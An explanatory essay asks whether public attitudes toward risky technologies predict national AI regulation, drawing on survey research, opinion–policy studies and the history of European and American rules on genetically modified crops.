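# Do national attitudes toward risky technology predict how countries regulate AI?

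## The question and what would count as an answer

Countries differ in how their people view risky technologies and in how strictly their governments regulate them. One explanation is that governments regulate more strictly where the public is more cautious. If so, opinion surveys should help predict which governments will restrict artificial intelligence (AI) and which will mostly leave it alone.

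Americans largely accepted genetically modified crops, while many Europeans resisted them. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that binds every member state, seems to repeat that pattern, even though Americans now tell pollsters more often than Germans do that AI makes them nervous. So either attitudes toward crops are a poor guide to attitudes toward AI, or something other than public nervousness led to the laws, or both.

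### The four technologies

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in ways that do not occur through mating or natural recombination. Most of those on the market resist insects or viruses, or survive weedkillers. The three main concerns listed in the World Health Organization's *Food, genetically modified* (2014) are new allergies, the movement of inserted genes into human cells or gut bacteria, and the spread of those genes into wild plants and ordinary crops. Some groups also fear that a few chemical companies will control the seed market. WHO judges that the GM foods on international sale have passed safety assessments and are unlikely to harm health. More than 90% of American corn, upland cotton and soybeans now comes from engineered varieties, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*.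 Farmers in the EU may plant only one GM crop, a maize called MON810, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from Germany's food-safety office (BVL).

Nuclear power plants split uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction. The heat makes steam that spins turbines, and the used fuel stays radioactive after it leaves the reactor (International Atomic Energy Agency, *What is Nuclear Energy?*). According to the Energy Institute's *Nuclear power*, the technology supplies around 10% of the world's electricity. People fear another accident like Chernobyl in 1986 or Fukushima in 2011, and they object to waste that still has no settled long-term storage site.

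Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy, so that later generations can inherit the change. It differs from editing a patient's body cells, which doctors have already tried as a treatment for sickle-cell disease. People fear that descendants would inherit errors, and they worry about the practice's effects on society. WHO's *Human genome editing* records that in July 2019 the organisation's Director-General called any clinical use "irresponsible at this time".

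Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and few developers make it. "General-purpose" means one model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey that over 100 independent experts helped guide, focuses on these systems. In its summary, IISD, a sustainable-development institute, groups their risks into three kinds: malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons; malfunctions, up to and including loss of human control; and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy.

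Pollsters rarely ask about frontier AI. The large international surveys ask about "AI", or about products and services that use it, and a respondent may have a phone assistant or a customer-service chatbot in mind. Most respondents were probably not thinking of the systems that rules for frontier developers address.

### What a survey can measure

"Attitude" is a loose word for several different measures:

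- worry, as in whether a technology makes someone nervous
- expected benefit, for oneself or for the country
- moral acceptance, which can be missing even when a person thinks the technology is safe (heritable editing is the obvious case)
- trust in regulators, or in the companies that regulators are supposed to watch
- the wish for rules, sometimes in the form of a question about "more" or "less" regulation

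A country can rank high on one kind of attitude toward technology and low on another. Psychologists draw a related distinction between what people think, what they feel and how they act. Dreksler, Law and colleagues applied this distinction to roughly 1,800 survey questions about AI from 218 studies in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025). They found that the vast majority of the opinion questions concerned what people think, and far fewer covered feelings or behaviour, which may matter more for politics.

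British survey answers from 2023 show how much measures of public attitudes can differ. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of UK adults expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, while 14% worried about their current job. In another survey, 60% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Yet 68% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively. Judged by the "too little" question, the public wants strict rules, though the answers depend on what people believe the government is already doing. The confidence question is harder to interpret, because someone who expects the regulator to fail might demand a tougher law or might give up on regulation.

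Newer work keeps these measures separate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries including Brazil, China, Germany, India and the United States, treats support for regulation as the outcome, and perceived risk, trust in technology firms and trust in government as separate possible explanations. This is the right approach, because a study that combined them all into one "AI attitude score" would assume they are related instead of testing whether they are.

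Attitudes can also change quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI data, shows that the share of Germans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Ipsos (2026), the polling company behind those numbers, then found that the share had dropped from 49% to 37% in a single year, erasing the gain. Researchers ranking countries in 2025 and 2026 would therefore use different figures for Germany, even though its law was the same in both years.

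### What counts as strict

Regulatory strictness is how far a country's binding rules restrict a technology. The scale starts at no specific rule. Next is a disclosure duty, which lets the maker sell the product but requires them to label it or publish information about it. A licensing rule requires the maker to get permission first. A moratorium stops an activity for a time, and a ban stops it with no end date.

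Real laws can combine licences, disclosure duties and bans. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* describes EU rules for growing GM crops that require a company to get a renewable licence lasting at most ten years, label the product, and monitor it after sales begin. Since 2015, a member state can also ban an approved crop from its own territory, on grounds as broad as land use or public policy. Anyone who scores this system with a single number has to decide which of these rules matters most.

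Law in practice can also differ from law on paper. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, recounts one case in *Trading Uncertainties* (2008). The EU had a procedure for approving GM products, but a World Trade Organization panel held that the EU had in fact kept up a general moratorium from 1999 to 2003. Anyone who read only the statute would have recorded a licensing system. Enforcement can also be weaker than the statute, as when a legislature passes a severe law and then funds no inspectors.

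European regulation has a reputation for following the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protective measures. This can mean that a regulator may act before the harm is proven or, more strictly, that a developer must first show that a product is safe, which is hard for anything without a track record. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a dilemma in regulating AI, where early rules may entrench measures that don't work but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

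The precautionary principle belongs to law and official practice, not survey data. Using it as a proxy for what the public feels would make the argument circular, because we would infer a cautious public from strict rules and then use that caution to explain the rules. Officials can also become cautious before the public does. According to Jasanoff, British scientists and policymakers took a more precautionary line on biotechnology than their American counterparts even before "mad cow" disease became widely known and damaged the standing of official experts.

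### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say that attitudes predict regulation can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The question may be whether, at a given time, countries with more worried publics have stricter laws. Testing this requires asking comparable samples in many countries the same question at about the same time, scoring each country's law, and trying to rule out other differences between countries. Many things follow similar geographic patterns, so any two of them will tend to correlate. *Cross-cultural correlations must be interpreted with caution* gives an example: the number of spices in a country's recipes correlates with its national income, but this doesn't show that income determines how people season their food.

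The question may also be whether opinion changes first and law follows. Testing this requires surveys that repeat the same wording over many years, so that changes in opinion can be compared with the dates when governments proposed and passed their rules. The order matters because lawmaking can also change opinion. When a parliament debates a law, newspapers can cover the dangers and make people more worried. The German drop of 2025–26 came after the EU had adopted the AI Act, so it did not cause that law. Few good surveys of this kind exist for AI. Dreksler and colleagues know of no comprehensive, long-running tracker in the United States, and name one German and three British efforts as the closest equivalents elsewhere.

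The strongest version of the claim is that public opinion about an old technology predicts how a country will regulate a new one. Supporting it would require attitude data that predate the new rules, and predictions more accurate than a simple guess from a country's wealth or how it usually legislates. Even within biology, there is reason to doubt the claim. Jasanoff found that British policy was the most permissive in Europe toward cloning and embryo research, although hostility to GM crops was stronger in Britain than elsewhere in Europe. The United States introduced GM crops quickly and with little public dispute, but had a long fight over cloning and stem cells. Germany was cautious about both. If caution about crops does not carry over to embryo research, it would be surprising for it to carry over to software.

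None of these three claims is about cause. A forecaster can use a correlation without knowing why it holds, as long as whatever produces it stays in place. Someone who hopes to change a country's rules by changing public attitudes needs evidence that attitudes affect the rules, because other causes could produce the same pattern. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, for instance, seeks to explain the split over genetically modified crops mainly through changes in how European politics handled risk in general. If that explanation is right, public resistance to the crops may be one part of a wider shift, and a poll about crops alone would miss the rest.

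### Why the test is hard

Few countries have both good surveys and settled AI rules. With ten independent countries, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.63 or stronger, where 1 is a perfect match, 5% of the time. With thirty, that threshold is about 0.36. In the smaller sample, researchers could easily miss a real but moderate link between opinion and law, and if they did find one, they would tend to overestimate its strength.

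Countries are hard to treat as independent cases because neighbours copy each other, share histories and sign the same treaties. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who raised it about the customs of neighbouring tribes. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) warn that ignoring such links raises the rate of false positives, where a study finds a relationship that doesn't exist.

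The EU is an extreme case because its members can share the law being studied. In an invented example, ten countries belong to a union with one strict AI law, and the share of people worried about AI ranges from 52% to 78% across them. Two countries outside the union have lax laws, and only a minority of people in each is worried.

| Legislature | Countries | Share worried | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
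| The union | 10 | 52% to 78% | strict |
| Country A | 1 | 41% | lax |
| Country B | 1 | 35% | lax |

A spreadsheet with one row per country shows twelve matches out of twelve, but only three legislatures made a decision, because ten of the rows are for the union and reflect the same one. If opinion had nothing to do with law, and each law were as likely to be strict as lax, three independent matches would occur by chance one time in eight, which is too often to count as proof. Treating all twelve rows as independent would make the evidence look overwhelming, by wrongly putting that chance at one in 4,096 (one half multiplied by itself twelve times). Counting the union's rows as ten matches also obscures evidence against the theory, since a public at 52% and a public at 78% live under the same rules.

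European countries can still serve as evidence on questions that each country decides for itself. France and Germany made opposite choices about nuclear power, and since 2015 each member state has been able to refuse GM cultivation, so the countries are closer to separate cases on those questions, but not on the AI Act. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) cautions against applying one standard statistical correction, because the right correction depends on why the countries resemble each other.

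Dreksler and colleagues point out that small differences in terminology can produce vastly different survey answers, and so can the time horizon in a question about automation (five years or a lifetime). Translation can add to the problem. A word for "nervous" may be mild in one language and close to a medical complaint in another, so a ten-point gap between two countries could come partly from the translation.

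Surveys also differ in whom they sample. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used nationally representative samples, interviewed by phone in countries such as Germany and Japan and face to face in countries such as Brazil and India. Online panels are cheaper, but they include only people who are online and have signed up to answer surveys. Where internet access is patchy, these people tend to be urban, more educated and richer, so high enthusiasm for AI in such a sample may reflect the views of the country's professionals better than those of its population. Face-to-face interviews can also distort results, because some people soften their views in front of a stranger.

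The last difficulty is that nobody can observe strictness directly, so somebody has to read the laws and score them. In 2001, someone who scored EU crop policy by reading the statute would have reached a quite different number from someone who counted approvals, and each could have defended the result. An index builder who already believes that Europeans are cautious could easily arrive at scores that confirm it. The simplest protection is to have people score the laws before they see any opinion data, and to publish separate scores for a law's text and its enforcement.

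## How public attitudes can become rules, and what else shapes rules

Public attitudes can affect a law only if they reach the people who write it. People can express their views by voting in elections or referendums, protesting, choosing what to buy, or answering official consultations. Each of these channels captures a different part of public opinion, so a view that most people hold can reach lawmakers through one channel but not another.

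### The channels

Elections give governments some reason to please the majority, but they work poorly for any single issue because one vote has to cover every issue. Someone who dislikes GM food may still vote for the party that approves it because they prefer its tax policy. A party gains by taking up the issue only if enough voters would switch parties over it, and if all the large parties agree, those voters have no large party to switch to. In the EU, national ministers vote together on some rules, such as those on GM crops, and voters in one country can't remove another country's minister.

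Matsusaka (2025) found that 66% of the time, American state legislators voted the way most people in their district wanted. Voting by coin toss would give 50%. The data, described in an earlier draft (Matsusaka 2024), cover 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force a referendum on a law by collecting signatures. The referendums show what voters wanted without relying on a survey. But laws that provoke a petition are unusually contentious, so the figure may not hold for ordinary laws.

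Referendums avoid the problem of one vote covering every issue, because voters decide on one law at a time. But in the kind Matsusaka studied, voters can only uphold or repeal laws the legislature has already passed. They can repeal a rule they find too strict but can't create a new one, which is what a public worried about a new technology is likely to want. In many countries, citizens can't force a national vote at all.

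Protest shows how strongly people feel, which a survey percentage doesn't show. Protesters can't pass laws, so they usually need a party with a real chance of governing, or of deciding who governs, to adopt their demand. Political scientists have studied this process in twelve democracies' reactions to the Fukushima accident. Jasanoff attributes Germany's extra caution about biotechnology partly to pressure from the Green Party. But parties in government also compromise. Under Renate Künast, a Green agriculture minister, Germany moved away from its categorical opposition to GM crops, while Künast promised large subsidies for organic farming.

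Even a minority of shoppers can get a product taken off the shelves without any law. If a tenth of customers avoid an ingredient and the rest don't care, a supermarket that can replace it cheaply will do so. The United States has permissive rules on GM crops, but the organic farming lobby there made sure that GM products could not carry the "organic" label, which gave shoppers a way to avoid them. Buyers don't have this influence when they can't tell which products use the technology or have no alternative. Households can't tell whether their electricity came from a nuclear plant, and loan applicants don't choose the bank's software.

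Governments can also ask people directly. In Britain, an advisory commission recommended farm-scale trials of GM crops and a nationwide consultation, and the government held both, calling the consultation *GM Nation?*. Such consultations normally produce a report, which ministers may ignore. Participants tend to care more about the issue than the average person, and companies can pay staff to write their submissions. Jasanoff's most notable example of a split between policy and public opinion is also British: the government firmly supported GM farming while the public overwhelmingly rejected it.

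### Why salience matters

Salience is how much the public and politicians care about an issue compared with others at a given time. It is separate from which policy people prefer. Suppose 70% of people favour a stricter rule on some chemical but never think about it after the survey ends. A politician who ignores them loses nothing, while the companies that make the chemical read every amendment. When the issue gets into the news, voters learn what the government is doing and politicians learn what voters think, so ignoring the majority becomes riskier.

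The Loop's *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making* says public opinion can affect policy only when an issue is highly salient. It gives the example that most people have a view on tuition fees, but few have one on whether vocational schools should offer more maths.

The broadest European evidence comes from Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018), in *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*. They took 20 specific policies, such as a smoking ban in bars, and compared public opinion in surveys from up to 31 countries with whether each policy was in place at the time. Policy agreed with the majority in 63% of cases. The link between opinion and policy was about equally strong in every country but varied greatly by issue. Policy matched the majority in every country with data when the issue was military involvement in Afghanistan,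 but in 7% of those countries when it was warnings to drivers and pregnant women on alcohol bottles.

Rasmussen and colleagues measured salience by coverage in the *Financial Times* and found that agreement was more likely on issues with more coverage. Coverage explained only part of the difference between issues. They also found that policy followed the level of public support more closely on more salient issues, but only when they scored each policy as present or absent, not when they allowed for partial measures. So the evidence supports a weaker claim than The Loop's: salience makes the majority more likely to get its way, but other things about an issue matter too.

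Policy can follow opinion closely and still often go against the majority. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) studied 39 policies across the American states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Both can be true if, for example, every state adopts a rule once support for it passes 65%. Opinion then predicts perfectly which states have the rule, but every state with support between 50% and 65% lacks a rule that most of its people want. Opinion can predict which countries will be stricter as long as policy follows it, even if the threshold for adopting a rule is unfairly high.

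*Democratic deficit on salient issues* found that policy in the American states came somewhat closer to majority opinion on seven prominent health and immigration issues. States were more likely to change a policy to suit the majority when that majority was lopsided. But studies of prominent issues may overstate how closely policy follows opinion. The sociologist Paul Burstein argues that researchers should examine a representative sample of policies, including obscure ones, because most work on opinion and policy covers only prominent topics.

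Salience can also change much faster than attitudes. A sudden accident or scandal that puts a risk on the political agenda, known as a focusing event, can make politicians act on a worry people have had for years. Two countries with identical survey results could therefore end up with different laws because only one had an accident.

### What "more regulation" means

Many surveys ask whether the government should regulate something more or less than it does now. The answer depends on two things, how much regulation people want and how much they already have. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien made this the basis of a model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In the same way, the public calls for more of a policy when the current level is below what it prefers:

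*demand for more regulation = preferred level − current level*

Take two invented countries and a strictness scale from 0 to 10.

| | Preferred level | Current level | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Country B | 5 | 2 | 3 |

People in B want less regulation than people in A, and less even than A already has. A poll question about whether there should be more regulation will still find more demand in B, but only because B's rules are so light that they fall further short of what people there want. Using this question to rank the two publics by caution would get the order backwards.

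Demand can also change when nobody's preferences do. If A's government cut its rules from 7 to 4, demand there would rise from 1 to 4, and a newspaper might report that the public had turned against the technology. If every government gave its people exactly what they wanted, demand would be zero everywhere. Nobody could then tell from the survey which countries had strict rules, even though public opinion would have determined the rules in every country.

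Wlezien tested the model on American spending from 1977 to 1991, because budgets provide a clear number every year. He measured net support for more defence spending by subtracting the percentage of people who said the country was spending too much from the percentage who said too little. He then compared yearly changes in net support with changes in appropriations. He couldn't observe the public's preferred level of spending directly, so he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. Each 1% rise in defence appropriations, after inflation, was associated with a fall of 2.7 points in net support. With only fifteen yearly observations, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect remained when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

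The public reacted much less to social spending. A 1% increase across five social programmes combined went with a fall of only 0.18 points. When he looked at each programme separately, he found a reliable reaction to its own budget only for welfare. He suggests that people hear about the defence budget and about social spending in general, but not about the money for each programme.

Technology rules are more like the obscure programmes than like defence. People have no annual figure for how strictly their government regulates AI, so many will guess. The equation then uses the level people *think* they have. If people in Country B wrongly believed their rules were at 4, their demand would be 1, the same as in A.

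Surveys could avoid the problem by asking people what level they prefer, for example whether a developer should need a licence before releasing a model. But Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) report in *What moves (spending) mood?* that surveys almost never ask for preferred levels. Using American data from 1973 to 2019, they also found that demand for social spending responds to which party holds the presidency, independently of how much the government spends. People may assume that a Democratic president is raising social spending and ask for less of it. If they make similar guesses about technology, demand for regulation could fall after an election before any rule has changed.

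### When rules and politicians shape opinion

In the thermostat model, a new law changes how much *more* regulation people want. Laws and politicians can also change what people believe about a technology, so a match between opinion and policy doesn't show that opinion came first. Rasmussen and colleagues measured opinion and policy at the same time, and they acknowledge that some of the agreement they found may come from citizens adopting political leaders' arguments.

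British embryo research shows how officials can build support for a rule. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing experiments on human embryos for up to fourteen days, about when the first trace of a nervous system appears. Most biologists see no sharp line at any stage of development, but the committee's line was easy to see and understand, and according to Jasanoff nearly everyone involved accepted it, including ordinary people. A survey taken after the 1990 law would have shown that policy and opinion agreed, but not that the committee had helped produce that agreement.

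Regulation, or the lack of it, can also influence public attitudes. *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Howell, 2025) discusses an analysis of a 2023 Ipsos survey in 31 countries. People in more democratic countries trusted AI less, and people in richer, more educated and more democratic countries were more nervous about it. Howell asks whether they distrusted AI because nobody had regulated it yet. The survey can't show whether they did. If they did, passing a strict law should make people less worried, and later surveys would find less worry in countries with strict laws.

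Reverse causation might create a link between worry and strictness. If debate over a strict law frightened people, the country would have both a strict law and a worried public, even if worry hadn't led to the law. If the law reassured people instead, it might hide the influence of their earlier worry.

### Industry, trade, institutions and law

Even if public opinion forms before the rules do, organised interests may explain the rules better. Governments have a reason to go easy on an industry that employs many voters and pays a lot of tax. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) explains the transatlantic split over GM crops through interest groups and their ability to organise. One strength of this explanation is that companies and campaign groups follow regulation even when voters don't. The main objection is that the size of an industry partly results from regulation,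 since companies grow where the rules and the customers let them. Industry size also can't fully explain the rules, because Germany has long had one of the world's largest chemical industries and was still among the most cautious countries in Europe about biotechnology.

Governments also regulate for trade reasons. They may use safety rules to keep out foreign competitors, or copy the rules of a large export market so that their own companies can sell there. Protectionism is a poor explanation for the EU's restrictions on GM crops, because the restrictions also kept European farmers from planting them, though the United States treated the restrictions as an illegal trade barrier. International trade rules seem to have affected the arguments more than they decided the outcome. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* describes how these rules helped supporters of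 GM crops argue that science could establish the risks, while a crisis in the EU strengthened opponents who wanted more openness and public participation. The resulting policy combined both views.

Regulatory institutions determine who can start a rule and who can block one. Where many bodies can block a change, a country tends to keep its existing policy, whether that is a ban or no rule at all. Institutions usually change slowly, so they can't explain a sudden change in policy alone. They also seem to have less effect than theorists expected on whether policy follows public opinion. Rasmussen and colleagues found no detectable effect from electoral systems, federal structures, EU membership or the balance between parliament and government. They did find a difference between countries with one parliamentary chamber, where the predicted chance that policy would match the majority was 69%,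 and countries with two, where it was 57%. That result doesn't show whether institutions make rules stricter.

Legal tradition is the last of the usual explanations for why countries' rules differ. Germany's constitution commits the state to protecting human dignity, and its legislature has preferred firm bans with narrow exceptions in laws on embryos. But Britain and the United States, which share the common-law tradition, regulated GM crops and embryo research differently. A legal tradition may influence the form a rule takes (a ban, a licence, a right to sue) more than how strict the rule is.

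Any of these causes could make public opinion seem to affect regulation more than it does. In a country with a large AI industry, many people might earn a living from AI and like it, and the government might not want to restrict it.

### Jasanoff: how nations judge evidence

Jasanoff thinks regulation follows lasting connections between a country's institutions and the way its people judge risks and benefits. She thinks neither economic interests nor public ignorance can explain the differences over biotechnology. She singles out three parts of political culture: how responsibility for risk is divided between the state and the market, how experts advise the government, and what kind of proof citizens expect from officials, which she calls "civic epistemology".

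American regulators treated genetic engineering as a source of products and left much of the risk to the market. British regulators also looked at the process itself. Britain's state-run health service has to care for people when an innovation harms them, and Jasanoff thinks this made the government more careful about what it allowed. Germany also worried about an alliance of science, industry and the state because of the country's history of abuses.

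Experts draw their authority from different sources in each country. In the United States, it comes mostly from their scientific standing, and leading molecular biologists there described genetic engineering as precise and predictable. British governments rely more on trusted individuals, such as Warnock, who have shown good judgment in public service. German committees try to include every important viewpoint, so that people who might object have already had their say.

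Citizens of different countries also expect different kinds of proof. Americans tend to trust claims that have survived open debate between opponents, preferably with numbers to support them. The British want demonstrations that an ordinary person can follow. The fourteen-day limit gave them one, but official assurances about GM crops did not. Germans want to see that the state has listened to everyone. On this view, two equally worried publics can end up with different rules because they have different ideas of what would settle the matter.

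The theory explains a great deal after the fact but predicts little beforehand. British political culture accounts for both permissive rules on embryo research and resistance to GM crops, but it's hard to see how someone who knew that culture well in 1980 could have predicted both. Jasanoff says explicitly that national history doesn't rigidly determine policy, which is sensible but makes the theory harder to refute. She also compares only a few countries in detail, so other differences between them could partly explain their policies.

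### Vogel: why Europe became stricter

Europe and the United States seem to have swapped places on strict regulation, which a theory based on lasting national habits also has to explain. The political scientist David Vogel, in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that new European rules have more often been stricter since. The Regulatory Review's summary of the book, also titled *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), includes pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and new drug approvals among its American examples. If Vogel is right, Americans accepted GM crops in the 1990s because of the politics of that period, not because of a permanent national tolerance of risk.

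Vogel explains the change with three developments. Public concern about these risks, and pressure on politicians to act, rose in Europe and fell in the United States. European policymakers became more supportive of strict rules, while American policymakers split along party lines. Europeans also became more willing to act before harm was proven, while sceptical American officials demanded more scientific certainty first. In Newswise's *Role Reversal*, a university press release about the book, he also says that one of two big factors was the EU's growing role as a regulator.

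This explanation gives public opinion a larger role than Jasanoff does, but only alongside the other two developments. Public concern about a risk might not lead to regulation if the governing party opposes regulation on principle, or if officials have to wait for conclusive proof. The explanation also implies that a survey from the 1980s would have been a poor guide to the rules of the 2000s.

Beinisch (2012), in a *Book Review* of Vogel's work, objects that he doesn't settle how to define and measure public opinion and policymakers' preferences in such different settings. She finds his factors better at organising the story than at explaining it. This seriously limits the theory's use for prediction, because someone who already knows that Europe became stricter can easily find signs that Europeans had become more worried. Critics also question how large the change was, since Vogel works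 from selected cases and a count across many more risks found only a small overall shift toward Europe.

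## Genetically modified crops

Vogel's explanation implies that European concern about GM crops rose before the rules tightened. The European Commission's surveys on biotechnology, conducted in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010, allow a rough check. But many of the important changes in shops and in law came between the 1996 and 1999 surveys, so it is hard to tell whether concern rose first.

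### What the surveys recorded

The polls come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey programme. The last one covered 30,800 people in 32 countries, according to the Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*.

The 1999 poll had 16,082 respondents in the fifteen countries then in the EU. Gaskell (2000) explains in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* that respondents judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Only three combinations of answers were common. Supporters considered the technology useful, morally acceptable and not very risky. Risk-tolerant supporters considered it risky but still worth encouraging. Opponents considered it useless, risky and morally wrong.

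Gaskell calls the people who gave one of these three combinations the "decided public". Opponents of GM food rose from 39% of that group in 1996 to 53% in 1999, but the group made up less than half of the 1999 sample. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32% to 21%.

On average, respondents opposed GM food, felt neutral about GM crops and strongly favoured genetic tests and medicines. Gaskell concludes that the wider public cared more about food safety and choice than about the environmental dangers that some activists stressed. A ban on planting GM crops therefore addresses what most people worried about less, and it leaves imported GM food on sale.

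In 2002, support for GM food rose in most EU countries, though not in Italy, France or the Netherlands, and a majority still did not support it, according to Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*. The recovery didn't last. Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, reports that the share of Europeans who viewed GM food positively fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010. By 2010, opponents outnumbered supporters three to one, and no country had a majority of supporters, according to the technology site Nanowerk.

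The American figures that Stephan cites can't be compared with Eurobarometer's 53%, because they measure how many people thought of the issue unprompted, not how many disapproved. When pollsters asked Americans an open-ended question about food labelling, only 1–2% named unlabelled GM products as a top concern. American concern peaked around 2001–02, during a campaign by a coalition of activist groups, and then faded.

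### How American and European rules separated

The United States assigned GM crops to existing regulatory agencies, and its approach has changed little since the 1980s, which leaves little for public opinion to explain. Companies often need only notify regulators. Regulators treat GM crops as "substantially equivalent" to conventional crops, so they don't require systematic monitoring after approval. In 2000, StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. This possible focusing event started a debate about reform, but no fundamental reform followed.

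In Europe, politicians often acted before the public took an interest. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) traces the early disputes. In Denmark, public debate followed parliament's work on a 1986 law and faded by the end of the decade. In Germany, a parliamentary inquiry set off a public controversy. The EU adopted its first common rules in 1990, and they applied to any organism made by genetic engineering, whatever its new trait. Europe therefore had separate laws for GM crops years before the public in most of its countries paid attention to the crops.

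In the early 1990s the disputes died down, and by the middle of the decade Europe seemed to be drifting toward American practice. Supporters of biotechnology were pressing for laxer rules. In 1996 the British company Zeneca introduced a clearly labelled GM tomato purée, which sold well at first. Stephan points out that people were uneasy even then. According to research published in 1994, a sizeable majority of Europeans thought farm biotechnology harmful, and 85% wanted stricter regulation. But few people were acting on their unease, so it did not stop the drift.

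Then GM crops became a prominent issue. Mad cow disease (BSE) damaged trust in food regulators, who had failed to foresee the danger. Monsanto, an American seed company, shipped GM soybeans to Europe and refused to label them. In Austria, the country's first field trial of a GM crop became a political scandal in spring 1996.

Early in 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. Austrian opinion probably moved before Austrian policy. Austrians were the least supportive public in the EU in the 1996 poll, and the scandal preceded the ban, although the popular initiative against biotechnology came only in April 1997. The order was different in France, where a Greenpeace campaign in late 1996 got only moderate press coverage. According to Seifert, the French government itself raised public awareness by withholding authorisation from a GM maize that the EU had approved.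 A new government reversed the decision, held a citizens' conference in 1998, and faced mass protest in 1999.

The 1996 poll was a poor guide to where policy would change. Seifert reports that controversy brought major policy changes from 1997 onwards in seven countries, namely Austria, France, Great Britain, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Luxembourg. Gaskell ranks all fifteen EU countries by their support for biotechnology in 1996. Counting from the least supportive, the seven have an average rank of 7.4 and the other eight 8.5, which is almost no difference. Someone forecasting from the poll would have got Austria right and Greece badly wrong, since the Greek public was among the more supportive in 1996 but the most hostile in 1999. The comparison slightly understates the poll's value as a predictor, because Denmark and Germany were hostile in 1996 but had already legislated, so they had less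 left to change.

British supermarkets began withdrawing GM food before British law changed. In 1998 Iceland, a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, declared its own-label products GM-free. Other chains followed, more to protect their competitive position than because of safety concerns. That summer Arpad Pusztai, a food researcher, said on television that he had evidence of harm from GM food, and his employer fired him. When other scientists backed him in February 1999, the subject led the national news for more than a week. The withdrawals were partly a response to public worry, but they also added to it. People in Gaskell's focus groups took them as confirmation that GM food was unsafe: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

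By this time the EU had stopped approving new GM products. No law established this de facto moratorium, so accounts date it differently. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) dates it from 1998 to 2004, while the WTO panel found a moratorium from 1999 to 2003. Eurobarometer polls can't show whether public opinion turned against GM products before approvals stopped. The moratorium began after the 1996 poll, and by the 1999 poll respondents had already seen national bans, GM products removed from shops, and news coverage of the issue.

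The order is clearer for the laws that followed, which all came after the hostile 1999 poll. In the early 2000s the EU brought in its labelling and monitoring duties, made companies trace GM products through the supply chain, set tough limits on accidental mixing with ordinary crops, and created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess the science. Yet support was already recovering in 2002, while the rules were still getting stricter. Lawmakers may have been responding to the level of opposition, which was still high, rather than to the trend. The stricter rules may also have reassured some people, as Wlezien's thermostat model would suggest, though Eurobarometer's questions about GM food don't directly measure demand for regulation.

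In 2006 the WTO panel ruled against the EU on all the major issues in its dispute with the United States, but the ruling did not resolve the dispute. The Commission tried and failed to make countries repeal their national bans. Pressure from trade law could not make these governments accept crops that most of their citizens disliked, although some governments might have kept their bans to protect farmers or organic exporters rather than because of public opinion.

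### Votes and bans inside Europe

Decisions by EU members are a better test than a comparison of Europe with the United States, which gives only two cases that differ in too many ways. When a company applies to sell a GM product, EFSA assesses its safety and the Commission drafts a decision. Experts from the member states then vote on the draft. If they reach no decision, it goes to a more senior body, originally ministers in the Council and later an Appeal Committee. Approving or rejecting the draft requires a qualified majority, which since late 2014 has meant 55% of the countries with 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches it, the Commission can approve the product itself.

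Every government receives the same scientific opinion on the product it is voting on, so differences in the evidence can't explain why governments disagree. Their disagreement is unusual, because most Council votes are close to unanimous. *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement* (2017) summarises Mühlböck and Tosun's analysis of votes from 2004 to 2014. Ministers whose publics were more concerned about GM products were less likely to vote for them, and the effect was statistically significant. Ministers from green parties were also more likely to vote against, while those from farmers' parties voted according to the structure of their country's agriculture. France's votes seem to have shifted gradually with public opinion, and Ireland's with changes of government.

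Smart and colleagues studied 61 expert ballots and 57 senior ones held between 2003 and 2015. They found that votes varied by country, but apparently not by the type of crop or its use. This fits the idea that governments follow public opinion, but any other lasting national trait, such as a large organic sector, could explain it equally well, and Smart and colleagues did not test which trait was responsible. Mühlböck and Tosun name Finland as the country that always voted yes, whereas Smart and colleagues name the Netherlands.

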